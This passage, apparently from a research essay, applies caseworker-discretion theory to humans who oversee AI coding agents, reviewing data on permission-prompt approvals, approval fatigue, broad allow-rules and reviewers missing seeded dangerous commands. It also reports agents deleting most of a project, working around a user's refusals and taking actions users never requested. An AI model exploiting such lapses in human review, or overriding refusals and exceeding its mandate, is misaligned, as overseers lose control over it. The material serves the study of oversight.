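An official who starts from someone else's recommendation has to decide when to override it. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) treats each override as drawing on a limited budget. An override may use up a scarce housing place or attract a manager's attention, so a caseworker who overrides one recommendation today may be less able to override another tomorrow.

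In their model, the caseworker has *k* overrides left and *τ* periods to go, including the current one. Each period brings a choice between two households. The default is to help the needier household, but sometimes the other one would benefit more, and the extra benefit from choosing it is the gain, Δ. The best policy is to override when

Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

where V is the total benefit that the caseworker can expect from the periods and overrides that remain. The right-hand side is what an override would be worth if the caseworker saved it.

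Suppose a caseworker has one override left and two periods to go. The default is the best choice half the time, and the other half of the time an override would bring an average gain of 10. Saving the override is therefore worth 5 on average, so the caseworker should use it now only for a gain of at least 5. If the gain would be 3, the caseworker follows the default despite knowing it is wrong. Caseworkers who rarely override the default may therefore still disagree with it often.

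If every gain doubled, the threshold would double too, and the caseworker would override just as often. Pokharel and colleagues prove in general that raising the stakes of every case by the same proportion doesn't change the override rate. The rate does depend on how the gains vary from case to case. If most are small but a few are enormous, the caseworker should hold back and wait for one of those few, but there is little reason to wait if the gains are all fairly similar.

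Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelter or scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers had no official score to follow at the time, so the researchers trained a simple decision tree on 34 facts about each household to predict the usual placement, and counted any departure from its prediction as an override. Some of these "overrides" may just be cases in which the caseworker had information that the tree didn't use.

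The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. They were also higher in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, than in most later months, and December's odds were about 41% lower than October's. Pokharel and colleagues describe these patterns without explaining them. They look like the result of people overriding more freely when their budget is new, but the Monday increase could have another cause. Households that wait through the weekend may be in worse shape by Monday, which could lead to more unusual placements even if no one were working within a budget.

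There are further reasons to doubt the budget explanation. In the model, using an override means moving a household up from shelter to transitional housing. But in St. Louis the calendar pattern was clearer for moves from transitional housing down to shelter, which save transitional places. Upgrades alone were not reliably more common on Mondays or in October. The model's simulations also give little support for a strong early peak. When gains are fairly similar, overrides are spread almost evenly over time, and in the two-period examples early use was slightly more common only when gains were nearly identical.

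The housing data fit the model better. After a week in which more households than usual had left transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to keep other households out of it. The odds were about 19% lower for a typical increase in departures. Upgrades also seemed to rise, but the evidence for that is weaker. The model predicts this pattern when overrides become easier, but as Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge, so does the simpler idea that people give out more of something when there is more of it. The model can explain why a sensible person might leave a known mistake alone, but the data don't yet show that caseworkers think this way.

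### Towards the cheapest outcome

Under pressure, patent examiners approve applications more often and appeals judges reject appeals more often. Both groups shift towards the decision that takes the least work to reach and defend. The table applies this explanation to the offices described above. The shift is well supported for patents and appeals, less well supported for inspections, and uncertain for the immigration board and the parole judges.

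| Office | Cheapest outcome | Why the alternative costs more |
|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Grant the patent | A rejection needs a search and written reasons, and the applicant may reply or appeal |
| Federal appeals judges | Uphold the ruling | Overturning it usually takes a longer, researched opinion |
| Immigration board | Uphold the immigration judge's decision | Only upholding could be done without an opinion |
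| Food inspectors | Cite nothing | A violation needs evidence, paperwork and perhaps an argument with the owner |
| Parole judges | Refuse parole | Release means departing from the status quo |

Saying that overloaded people choose the easiest outcome risks circular reasoning, since almost any outcome can look easy once people have chosen it. In the patent study, however, the law itself implies that granting a patent takes less work than refusing one. An examiner who can't state a reason for refusal has to grant the patent, and a notice granting it needs essentially no justification. Judge Ruggero Aldisert likewise warned in 1997, five years before the immigration surge, that busy courts might uphold some rulings because overturning them took too long.

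A preference for leaving things as they are could explain most of the results in the table equally well. Upholding a ruling, refusing parole and passing a restaurant all preserve the existing situation. The patent examiners are the exception, because granting a patent creates a new legal right. Their behaviour suggests that how much work a decision takes matters more than whether it preserves the status quo, although one office is weak evidence for a general rule.

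Some findings don't fit the rule so well. Ibanez and Toffel found that each extra violation at one establishment led the inspector to cite 1.51% more violations at the next, even though citing them takes effort. Two extra violations at the previous stop would offset almost all of the decline in citations from one more visit that day, so what inspectors have just seen can counteract the leniency that comes with a heavier workload.

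Reviewing many similar cases may also improve a reviewer's judgment. *Judicial Specialization and Deference in Asylum Cases on the US Courts* argues that repeated exposure to immigration board appeals helps judges oversee the board more effectively, though their own policy preferences affect how they use that expertise. This is compatible with Huang's results, which concern civil cases, because a court could get better at immigration appeals while having less time for everything else.

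Emergency doctors are the hardest case to fit to the rule. Chan found that, near the end of a shift, they accepted fewer patients and spent less time on those they accepted, but treating those patients cost more. This contradicts the rule if "cheapest" means cheapest for the organisation, so the rule holds only if the word means the least time and trouble for the decision-maker. Chan estimated that, in the hour after their work would normally end, doctors were willing to spend hospital resources worth eight times their market wage to protect their free time.

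## Are people who oversee AI agents in the same position as caseworkers?

Someone who oversees AI agents isn't a street-level bureaucrat by Lipsky's definition. A developer supervising three coding agents, for example, doesn't work for the state and may never meet the people a mistake would hurt. But Lipsky traced the coping habits to working conditions, which is why his theory could cover both teachers and judges. If he was right, overseers should ration their attention as caseworkers do when they work under the same conditions, but not otherwise.

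### The conditions that carry over

Caseworkers and people who oversee AI agents are both short of time. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) reports that in 2014, when Poland began sorting its unemployed with a computer program, each employment counsellor was responsible for 234 people on average. The overseer in the earlier load example has only 20 agents, but each one comes back to the overseer every five minutes.

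The comparison is weaker, though, because an overseer can often close an agent's window, while a Polish counsellor couldn't send anyone away. This difference perhaps matters less than it seems to, because demand may grow with supply here too, as Lipsky found with free services. For example, the developers who used Long and colleagues' dashboard ran one more agent at peak.

Overseers also have discretion over what to read, how closely to read it and what to reject, usually with nobody watching. They may have more freedom than caseworkers, since a developer can reject a command because it looks odd, while a caseworker has to point to a rule when refusing a benefit.

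Standards are unclear in both jobs. An instruction to review an agent's work doesn't settle whether the overseer should read every changed line or just check that the tests pass, and the employer may also want the work finished today. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials at six German agencies. Well-established oversight of digital projects generally existed only where the law required it, and few of the agencies had rules specific to AI. The officials described colleagues so overworked that overseeing an imperfect digital tool felt like one more burden. All six had taken an AI course that one of the researchers coordinated, so they may have been more alert to these problems than most officials.

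### The conditions that don't

Lipsky expected fear to make police officers see more danger than there was. People who oversee AI agents from a desk don't have this reason to be suspicious, because an agent can't hit anyone or start a classroom riot. Overseers may still fear blame, but that fear depends on whether anyone will trace a mistake back to them.

Losing face-to-face contact changes more, because some coping habits work only on people. A long queue may discourage a claimant enough to go home, but it won't discourage an agent. Maynard-Moody and Musheno also found kindness in their workers' stories. A caseworker might stay late for a client who has had a hard life, but a supervisor has no obvious reason to do that for an agent.

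Contact also gives caseworkers information. A counsellor who meets a homeless man can learn something that the official questionnaire doesn't cover. An overseer who reads a permission prompt mostly sees the agent's own description of its action, and has to look for anything else.

Caseworkers can also get help from each other. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, argue that casework in Danish job centres is collaborative, even though it looks solitary. Caseworkers rely on colleagues' notes, and in an earlier study of a family department, those who got stuck on a case asked colleagues for their view. An overseer could do the same, but probably not when requests arrive every few minutes and each one holds up an agent until somebody answers.

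### Faster than clients, and more alike

When a caseworker refuses a claim, the claimant may appeal weeks later or never. An agent can submit a different version of a rejected request within seconds, so a rejection may add to the overseer's load. Approving was already quicker than rejecting, and this extra work can widen the difference.

Agents can also share a flaw. A caseworker's clients have different lives, so a mistake about one is little evidence of a mistake about another, but 20 agents that run on the same model may all misread an instruction in the same way. A shared flaw can be easier for a careful overseer to find. An overseer who examines five of 20 agents has a one in four chance of finding a problem that only one of them has, but can see a problem that all 20 have by examining any one of them. However, an error that appears in every window may look normal, especially to someone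 who has already approved it several times.

The Polish program shows how many people one software change can affect. It put each unemployed person into one of three groups, which determined what help they could get. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, found that the ministry had tuned the formula to produce groups of chosen sizes, first 20%, 60% and 20% of the unemployed, and later 15%, 70% and 15%. The ministry's documents estimated that the later change would affect how more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people, were classified, but a counsellor who looked at one client at a time had no way to notice it.

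Finally, agents don't complain as clients do. A neglected client can telephone, write to a politician or make a scene at the counter. Lipsky thought these pressures were weak, but they sometimes bring a forgotten case back to someone's attention. A stuck agent may display an alert, but the developers in Long and colleagues' interviews often missed these. If the overseer has approved a harmful command, the agent doesn't display an alert at all, because it has detected no problem.

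### Who is the client?

In a welfare office, the person who asks for something is usually the one who suffers if the caseworker gets it wrong. When an AI agent asks for something, the overseer's mistake often harms someone else. Suppose a shop manager has told an agent to tidy up the customer database. The agent asks an overseer for permission to delete 4,000 records that it has identified as duplicates, but some of them aren't.

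| Possible client | Interest in the decision | How the overseer hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | It can't continue the task without an answer | A prompt on the screen |
| The user | The manager wants a clean list by noon | Messages and a deadline |
| The third party | A customer would lose her order history | Not at all, until it has gone |

The agent is the most visible of the three, but it is the least like a caseworker's client, because the overseer's job isn't to serve it. The user is more like a client. The check is supposed to protect the customer, who doesn't know that anyone is making a decision.

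The workers in Maynard-Moody and Musheno's study thought mostly about the person in front of them. If overseers also favor whoever is present, they will tend to approve, because the prompt and the deadline both encourage approval. This is an inference, since nobody in that study oversaw software. But patent examiners are in a similar position. They hear from the applicant, who can argue with a rejection, but rarely from the people who will later have to work around an invalid patent, and they grant more patents when time is short.

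Child protection is a counterexample. Staff who screen reports of abuse often decide without meeting the child, yet the child's safety dominates their discussions. This is partly because their job is to protect children and partly because a mistake can become a scandal. Saxena and Guha (2023) note in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* that agencies face severe public criticism both for removing children from their parents and for failing to remove a child who is then harmed. So an overseer can give great weight to an absent person, but probably only if the job's main purpose is to keep that person safe.

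### Developers and hired monitors

A developer who oversees their own agents is both the overseer and the user. They want the feature finished and gain directly from every quick approval, a bit like an applicant who can approve their own form. They also lose their own files if the agent deletes the wrong folder, so they have a reason to be careful about some kinds of harm but much less reason to worry about other kinds.

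An employee hired to monitor agents is closer to a caseworker. The monitor gains nothing from the task, can't choose the caseload, and answers to a manager who needs some way to judge the work. If the manager counts cleared requests, the monitor has the same incentive to favour easy ones that Blau's employment counsellors had. If the manager counts blocked actions, the monitor may block harmless ones.

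Lipsky's theory therefore fits monitors better than developers, although researchers so far know more about developers. Public agencies may end up with a mixture of the two. Schmitz and colleagues argue that much of the oversight will have to move to the departments that use the agents, because agents produce events too often for a separate compliance team to approve each one. Caseworkers in those departments would have to watch the agents on top of their caseloads.

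### When the computer makes a recommendation

Caseworkers have overseen simpler software for years. The Polish program, in use from 2014 to 2019, is the best documented case. It scored each unemployed person on 24 questions. It took eight of the answers from existing records, and the counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. About a third of the unemployed ended up in the third profile, which shut them out of nearly all the regular programmes. They couldn't appeal, but the counsellor could change the profile.

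Counsellors hardly ever changed the computer's result. In the early figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite, they changed 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put the share of changed profiles below 4%. Counsellors could accept the result without explanation, but they had to justify any change in writing. The software showed a warning that it recorded every change, and counsellors knew that the ministry could check.

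The counsellors were also in a hurry. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question they had to fill in, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. In a later article, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that staff were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it, partly because of how the policy and the offices worked. In *How Context Matters* (2025), Sztandar-Sztanderska adds that professional norms and the technology itself also played a part, and argues that earlier research focused too much on the limits of human thinking.

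However, some counsellors steered the result by choosing what to enter, so the low figures don't mean that counsellors agreed with the computer more than 96% of the time. The questionnaire asked why a person found it hard to take a job, and homelessness wasn't among the 22 possible answers. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for clients whose main problem was having no address. Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person landed in the third profile whatever the score. None of this appears in the records as a disagreement. People who oversee AI agents could also disagree without leaving a rejection in the log, by rewording a task or by stopping the agent and doing the job by hand.

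The program also changed who got attention afterwards. At one office, counsellors met people in the second profile as often as once a week and some in the third only twice a year. One overloaded counsellor, who had accepted the computer's sorting and rationed time by it, called it a big advantage not to have to take care of the third group, since it left time for "people who I can help". Creaming also continued, because the reform rewarded offices for getting people into jobs. A manager told staff to use a legal exception to give extra training to motivated people in the first profile, who needed it least.

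Software can also take up time it was meant to save. During two years of fieldwork at a child welfare agency, Saxena and Guha found that caseworkers had to collect the data the algorithms needed and repair the disruption when the algorithms worked badly, with no relief from their other deadlines.

### People who overrule the computer

Other evidence is more favorable to human judgment. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams of caseworkers decided whether to investigate 207 reports of child abuse or neglect. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of being placed outside the home within two years.

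Those teams discussed each case before looking at the score. When the score agreed with them, they moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question it. They treated mid-range scores as useless. When a score disagreed with them, they usually explained it away, for instance by saying that it gave too much weight to a family's past. A high score changed the decision only twice, and both times the team moved towards protecting the child.

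Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant link between scores and decisions, but their margin of error is wide. By a rough calculation from their figures, the odds of an investigation could still be three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The study also covers only one county, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

The caseworkers' independence from the computer doesn't prove that they were right, either. They didn't know exactly what went into the score. One said a score was probably low because the family's only history was a drink-driving charge, but the model didn't use parents' criminal records.

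A fault in a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a better test of accuracy. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) looked at cases where the tool had displayed a wrong estimate of risk. Staff were less likely to follow its recommendation in those cases than when the estimate was correct, as overseers should be, even though overruling it could require the extra effort of getting a supervisor's approval.

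Time and information may explain why staff in the two American counties resisted the computer while Polish counsellors deferred to it, though the three places differ in too many respects to be sure. The Colorado teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a case and could read the family's history and the original report before they saw the score, so they had something to compare it with. An overseer of AI agents usually has less time and often depends on the agent for the facts as well as the proposal, which is closer to the Polish situation. If this explanation is right, the American results show what people can do with an independent source of information, and are weak evidence that someone who reads only the prompt would do as well.

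### Is it just automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It could explain the Polish figures without Lipsky's account. On this view, counsellors accepted the profiles because they trusted the computer too much, and would have done so even with half as many clients.

The idea that staff trusted the program doesn't fit very well with what they said about it. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job centre staff called the program useless in their everyday work. People can defer to a tool they don't find useful, and many staff did let the computer's decision stand. But a counsellor who dislikes a result and accepts it to avoid writing a justification is coping with the job rather than trusting the program.

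Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, more directly tested the rival explanation that people over-trust machines in particular. In three experiments in the Netherlands, they gave people a prediction and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert, including in the third experiment, where the participants were 1,345 civil servants.

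In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice about a person when it matched a stereotype of that person's group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The civil servants didn't do this. They took part shortly after a Dutch scandal in which an algorithm had helped to wrongly accuse families of childcare benefit fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more cautious. In Colorado, too, people welcomed a score that agreed with them. An overseer may similarly be quickest to accept the claims they hoped to hear from an agent, such as that all the tests pass.

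These experiments used hypothetical decisions and nobody had a backlog, so they can't rule out that overload makes people rely on machines more. Both explanations could also be true, since a tired overseer could trust the agent too much and also want to avoid an argument with it. One way to distinguish them is to cut the workload or make disagreement easier. Either change should improve checking if coping is the main cause, even if people's opinion of the machine stays the same, but neither should help much if the main cause is automation bias.

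### Six predictions

The predictions below are inferences from research on other jobs, not findings about people who oversee AI agents. Several rely on seeded tests, in which someone mixes a known bad request in with the ordinary ones to see whether the overseer stops it, with safeguards so that approving it does no harm.

1. **More requests, weaker checks.** When the number of requests per overseer rises and the mix stays the same, overseers will spend less time on each and approve more of the bad ones. This has the strongest support, from the patent study. It is wrong if overseers catch the same share of seeded tests after their load doubles.

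2. **Private rules for what to read.** Overloaded overseers will settle into unwritten rules about which requests deserve attention, and two people with the same instructions will have different rules. If colleagues who face the same queue mostly read and skip the same items, or simply follow the written policy, the prediction fails.

3. **Absent people get less protection.** Overseers will miss more actions that would harm an outsider than actions that would do equal harm to themselves or the user. Equal catch rates for the two kinds of seeded test would refute this.

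4. **The easier answer wins.** If a rejection needs a written reason and an approval doesn't, overseers will let through more bad requests than they would if both answers took the same effort. The Polish figures point this way, but Allegheny County is a warning that the effect may be small. A trial in which the extra effort made no difference to the catch rate would count against it.

5. **Owners approve more than monitors.** Under the same load, developers will approve more harmful requests from their own agents than hired monitors will, and the gap will shrink if the monitors' employer rewards speed. The first half fails if developers do as well as monitors or better, and the second if rewarding speed leaves the gap unchanged.

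6. **Load matters more than the machine's authority.** Doubling an overseer's load will raise the approval of bad requests by more than telling the overseer that the requests come from an AI system instead of a human colleague. An experiment that varied both could refute this by finding that the label had the larger effect, which would favour automation bias as the explanation.

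## What do people do when agents keep asking for permission?

The largest body of evidence on permission prompts comes from Claude Code. Until recently, it asked by default before editing a file or running a command, and the user could refuse, approve the action once or, in the words of Anthropic's documentation, "allow it from then on". In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace this manual mode with an AI classifier that allows or blocks each action in the user's place. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), includes an experiment on human reviewers and figures on how people had been answering the prompts. Anthropic was arguing against manual approval, so its interpretation deserves some suspicion, but outsiders can't collect most of these data.

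### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

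The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6% of the time. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, the margin of error on the human figure is about two percentage points either way. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that the automatic reviewer would still have let 11% through. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed.

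The 13.6% figure may be too low for ordinary work, because the testers' own files weren't at risk. A developer might look harder at a command that could erase a week's work. Anthropic also didn't report how often the testers or the software refused harmless commands in the experiment. The comparison needs those rates because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%.

According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players of an online game caught about two thirds of the threats over 40,000 plays, roughly five times the testers' rate. The players had come to look for threats, while the testers were trying to get through a coding session. The people and the commands also differed, so the gap can't measure the effect of paying attention. But it suggests that many people can recognise a dangerous command when they are looking for one.

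### Tired, or used to it?

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people stop paying close attention as approvals pile up. The testers' results directly measure that decline but don't show that fatigue caused it.

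The testers may simply have learned that the prompts were harmless. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a chance from a run of identical results, gives a rough idea of how fast they could learn this. Someone who starts with no idea how common dangerous prompts are, and then sees *n* harmless ones in a row, should put the chance that the next is dangerous at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), which is 14% after five prompts and 2% after 50. By then, even a well-rested person would have good reason to read less closely, although missing a single dangerous prompt could do serious harm.

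The late group may also have contained more testers who click quickly, since they reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. If the dangerous command appeared after a set time, this would have lowered the late group's catch rate even if nobody's behaviour changed. Anthropic didn't report how it chose when the command appeared or how many testers were in each group. People may also hurry towards the end of any paid task.

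Developers' own accounts support both fatigue and learning. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee said reading and answering every prompt "really is exhausting". Another had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the agent was "asking for similar permissions". A third of the survey respondents who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time.

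A break should help a tired overseer, but it won't do much for one who has learned to expect harmless prompts.

### What an approval rate can't show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The company's earlier post gave 93%. Most requests are safe and a careful overseer would approve them too, so neither number is an error rate.

Suppose five requests in 1,000 are dangerous and the overseer never refuses a harmless one. A perfect overseer would approve 99.5% of requests, while one who caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. The difference is less than half a percentage point, and in real use, refusals of harmless but unwanted commands would hide it.

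The rise from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also make better requests. The mix of people answering has probably changed too, because those who trust the agent most can turn the prompts off and drop out of the count.

Reading prompts more closely wouldn't always help, either. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 review of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the format that gives the reviewer the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script, which the prompt doesn't show. Some commands in the scalex.dev game were ambiguous for a similar reason. Reading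 a developer's shell configuration file is harmless if it contains only preferences, but many developers keep secret access keys there.

Earlier research on consent screens found a similar problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites studies in which few users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested at installation, and people accepted dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. With agents, even reading each request carefully may not be enough, because the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

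### Turning the prompts off

Many people stop answering prompts altogether by creating allow-rules, which are standing permissions that let a class of actions through without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created one for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is practically the same thing. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone with a rule had one that lets almost anything through. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

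Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure includes people who did so only once, so it doesn't show how many usually work without prompts. The share of interactive sessions that started with prompts bypassed, 25%, is a better guide, though heavy users count for more because they start more sessions.

*1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), by the security company UpGuard, found a similar pattern in more than 18,000 configuration files from public code repositories. Developers don't usually publish these files, so the ones who did may be less careful than average. UpGuard also says broad rules can arise when someone keeps approving similar commands, because Claude may then propose a permission that covers all of them. A user who accepts a rule allowing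 any Python script, for example, also approves scripts that don't exist yet.

An allow-rule makes Lipsky's point about routines becoming policy literally true, because the software applies the rule every time, even to a command that would have made the person who wrote the rule hesitate.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and judged that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without permission prompts, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative (a few reports had both problems). One person turned off delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

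These reports can't show how much riskier it is to work without prompts, because nobody knows how many such sessions ended well. Turning prompts off can be sensible if the agent can't reach anything valuable. Salerno and colleagues found that 82.2% of their respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

### Plans and results get a closer look

The same users who approve 97% of single actions reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they haven't stopped paying attention to the agent in general. A plan is written in ordinary language, and users can tell from it whether they are about to get what they asked for.

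Users who reject plans aren't necessarily catching dangers. A developer might reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong database or does the work in an awkward order. Anthropic didn't report why users reject plans, but it has published their reasons for interrupting the agent during its work, which are a partial substitute. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. Users wanted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context in 32% of them, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Preventing harm isn't among the common reasons listed, although some corrections may have prevented it.

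Independent logs also show that users often push back against agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts.

They did so about equally often whether they wrote some of the code themselves or left virtually all of it to the agent. Yet sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 in sessions where people and agents wrote it together. An automated scanner counted the weaknesses, and the two kinds of session may have involved different work. Still, the result is consistent with people reacting to visible problems, such as a button that doesn't work, and missing flaws that have no visible effect.

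### Neglect, or a better use of attention?

Experienced users approve more automatically, but they also interrupt more. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Meanwhile, interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

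Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step to watching the work and being ready to step in. This is plausible, because people who had stopped watching would have little reason to interrupt more often.

However, the interruption rate could rise without people watching more closely. Anthropic counts interruptions per turn, and an agent that doesn't stop for approval may have longer turns, which leave more time for an interruption. Users without prompts also have to interrupt the agent to redirect it, which other users can do by refusing a prompt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

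The most experienced users may also have worked differently from ordinary users from the start, because they were so committed. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day.

From data on other companies' agents built on its models, Anthropic estimates that a human was involved in at most 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and at most 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, overseers are rationing their attention by the number of steps, and the work that is hardest to get right receives less step-by-step attention.

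Anthropic also found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, so the agent provides some of the oversight itself. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite in their sessions, where Claude asked for clarification in about 3% of turns and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%.

Watching and interrupting is probably a better use of attention for steering an agent than approving individual commands, because the overseer can judge the whole approach. It protects less well against a command that does permanent damage in a second. Such commands seem rare, since Anthropic classified only 0.8% of actions in the wider data as irreversible. But if that share applied to the 240 requests an hour in the earlier load example, the overseer would face about two irreversible actions every hour.

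### Which coping habits are these?

People who still see the prompts use their own rules to decide how closely to read them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Some mainly checked the file name, and others the command or title. Deadlines also changed what people read. One interviewee said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing work due in three hours.

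Most of this behaviour resembles a habit that Lipsky described, though some of the matches are loose.

| What overseers do | Closest coping habit | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without reading | Rubber-stamping | The judge relied on a probation officer, but the overseer relies on the agent that wants the approval |
| Write broad allow-rules | Routine | The rule is in a file, so an employer can inspect it |
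| Read only some kinds of request | Informal triage | Many people choose the same kinds, for good reasons |
| Skip the prompts and check the result | Redefining the job | There may be little to check if the agent can't reach anything valuable |
| Study plans, but not single actions | Good service for a few | One plan covers many actions, so this may protect more than it neglects |

### Do fewer prompts lead to better checks?

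The fall in the testers' catch rate seems to support the prediction that more requests lead to weaker checks. But the prediction is about the number of requests per hour, and the experiment compared early prompts with late ones. Like the study of food inspectors, the experiment can't show what would happen if the workload doubled.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to testing this, and its results suggest the opposite. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading bank transactions.

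One group had to approve or refuse all 18 actions, and approved 40% of the seven unrequested ones. For a second group, software allowed eight harmless actions automatically and asked people about the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. This group saw fewer prompts but approved 46% of the unrequested actions.

A third group first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then received about 11 prompts each and approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

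The third group's result is the hardest to interpret because its members saw only the actions their own rules had left open, and Yan recruited some of them after random assignment had ended. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Even the first group spent less than two and a half minutes on its decisions, so nobody was overloaded. The study therefore doesn't refute the prediction for busy overseers, but it is evidence against assuming that people will give the remaining prompts the attention they save.

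The prediction that overseers develop private rules has partial support. Salerno and colleagues' respondents differed in what they read, but 76.6% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is more agreement than the prediction implies, and coworkers who face the same queue might agree even more.

The prediction that overseers will choose the easier answer remains almost untested. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and found another way to continue. This shows how a refusal can create extra work, but nobody has yet varied the effort each answer takes and measured how often overseers catch bad requests.

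The evidence doesn't distinguish overload from automation bias either. A fixed tendency to trust machines would have kept the catch rate steady, so unless the late group contained different people, something must have changed during the testers' sessions. That change could as easily have been growing trust in the agent as growing fatigue.

None of these studies compared harm to outsiders with harm to the user, or developers with hired monitors. The paid testers fit neither group, since they didn't own the code and nobody had told them to look for danger. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 30.8% said they were more careful with permissions at work than on personal projects. This weakly suggests that, for these people, answering to an employer may matter more than owning the files.

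## How do overseers decide which agent to look at?

Someone overseeing several agents must choose which window to look at. A permission prompt identifies an action that needs a decision, but an agent that is doing the wrong thing may never send one. The most detailed evidence on how overseers choose comes from the 14 interviews and the dashboard trial that Long and colleagues, of Microsoft Research and Columbia University, carried out in the summer of 2026.

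### One main window and several side windows

Developers often decided where to look before the agents started. They commonly picked one primary task to follow closely and left checking the secondary tasks until later.

Ten of the 14 developers kept every active session visible at a glance. Five of these ten split their main screen among two to four sessions, but the windows became so small that details were easy to miss. The other four developers gave each agent a whole screen and had to leave one agent to see another. With all of these layouts, developers often missed updates when they turned away from a task even briefly.

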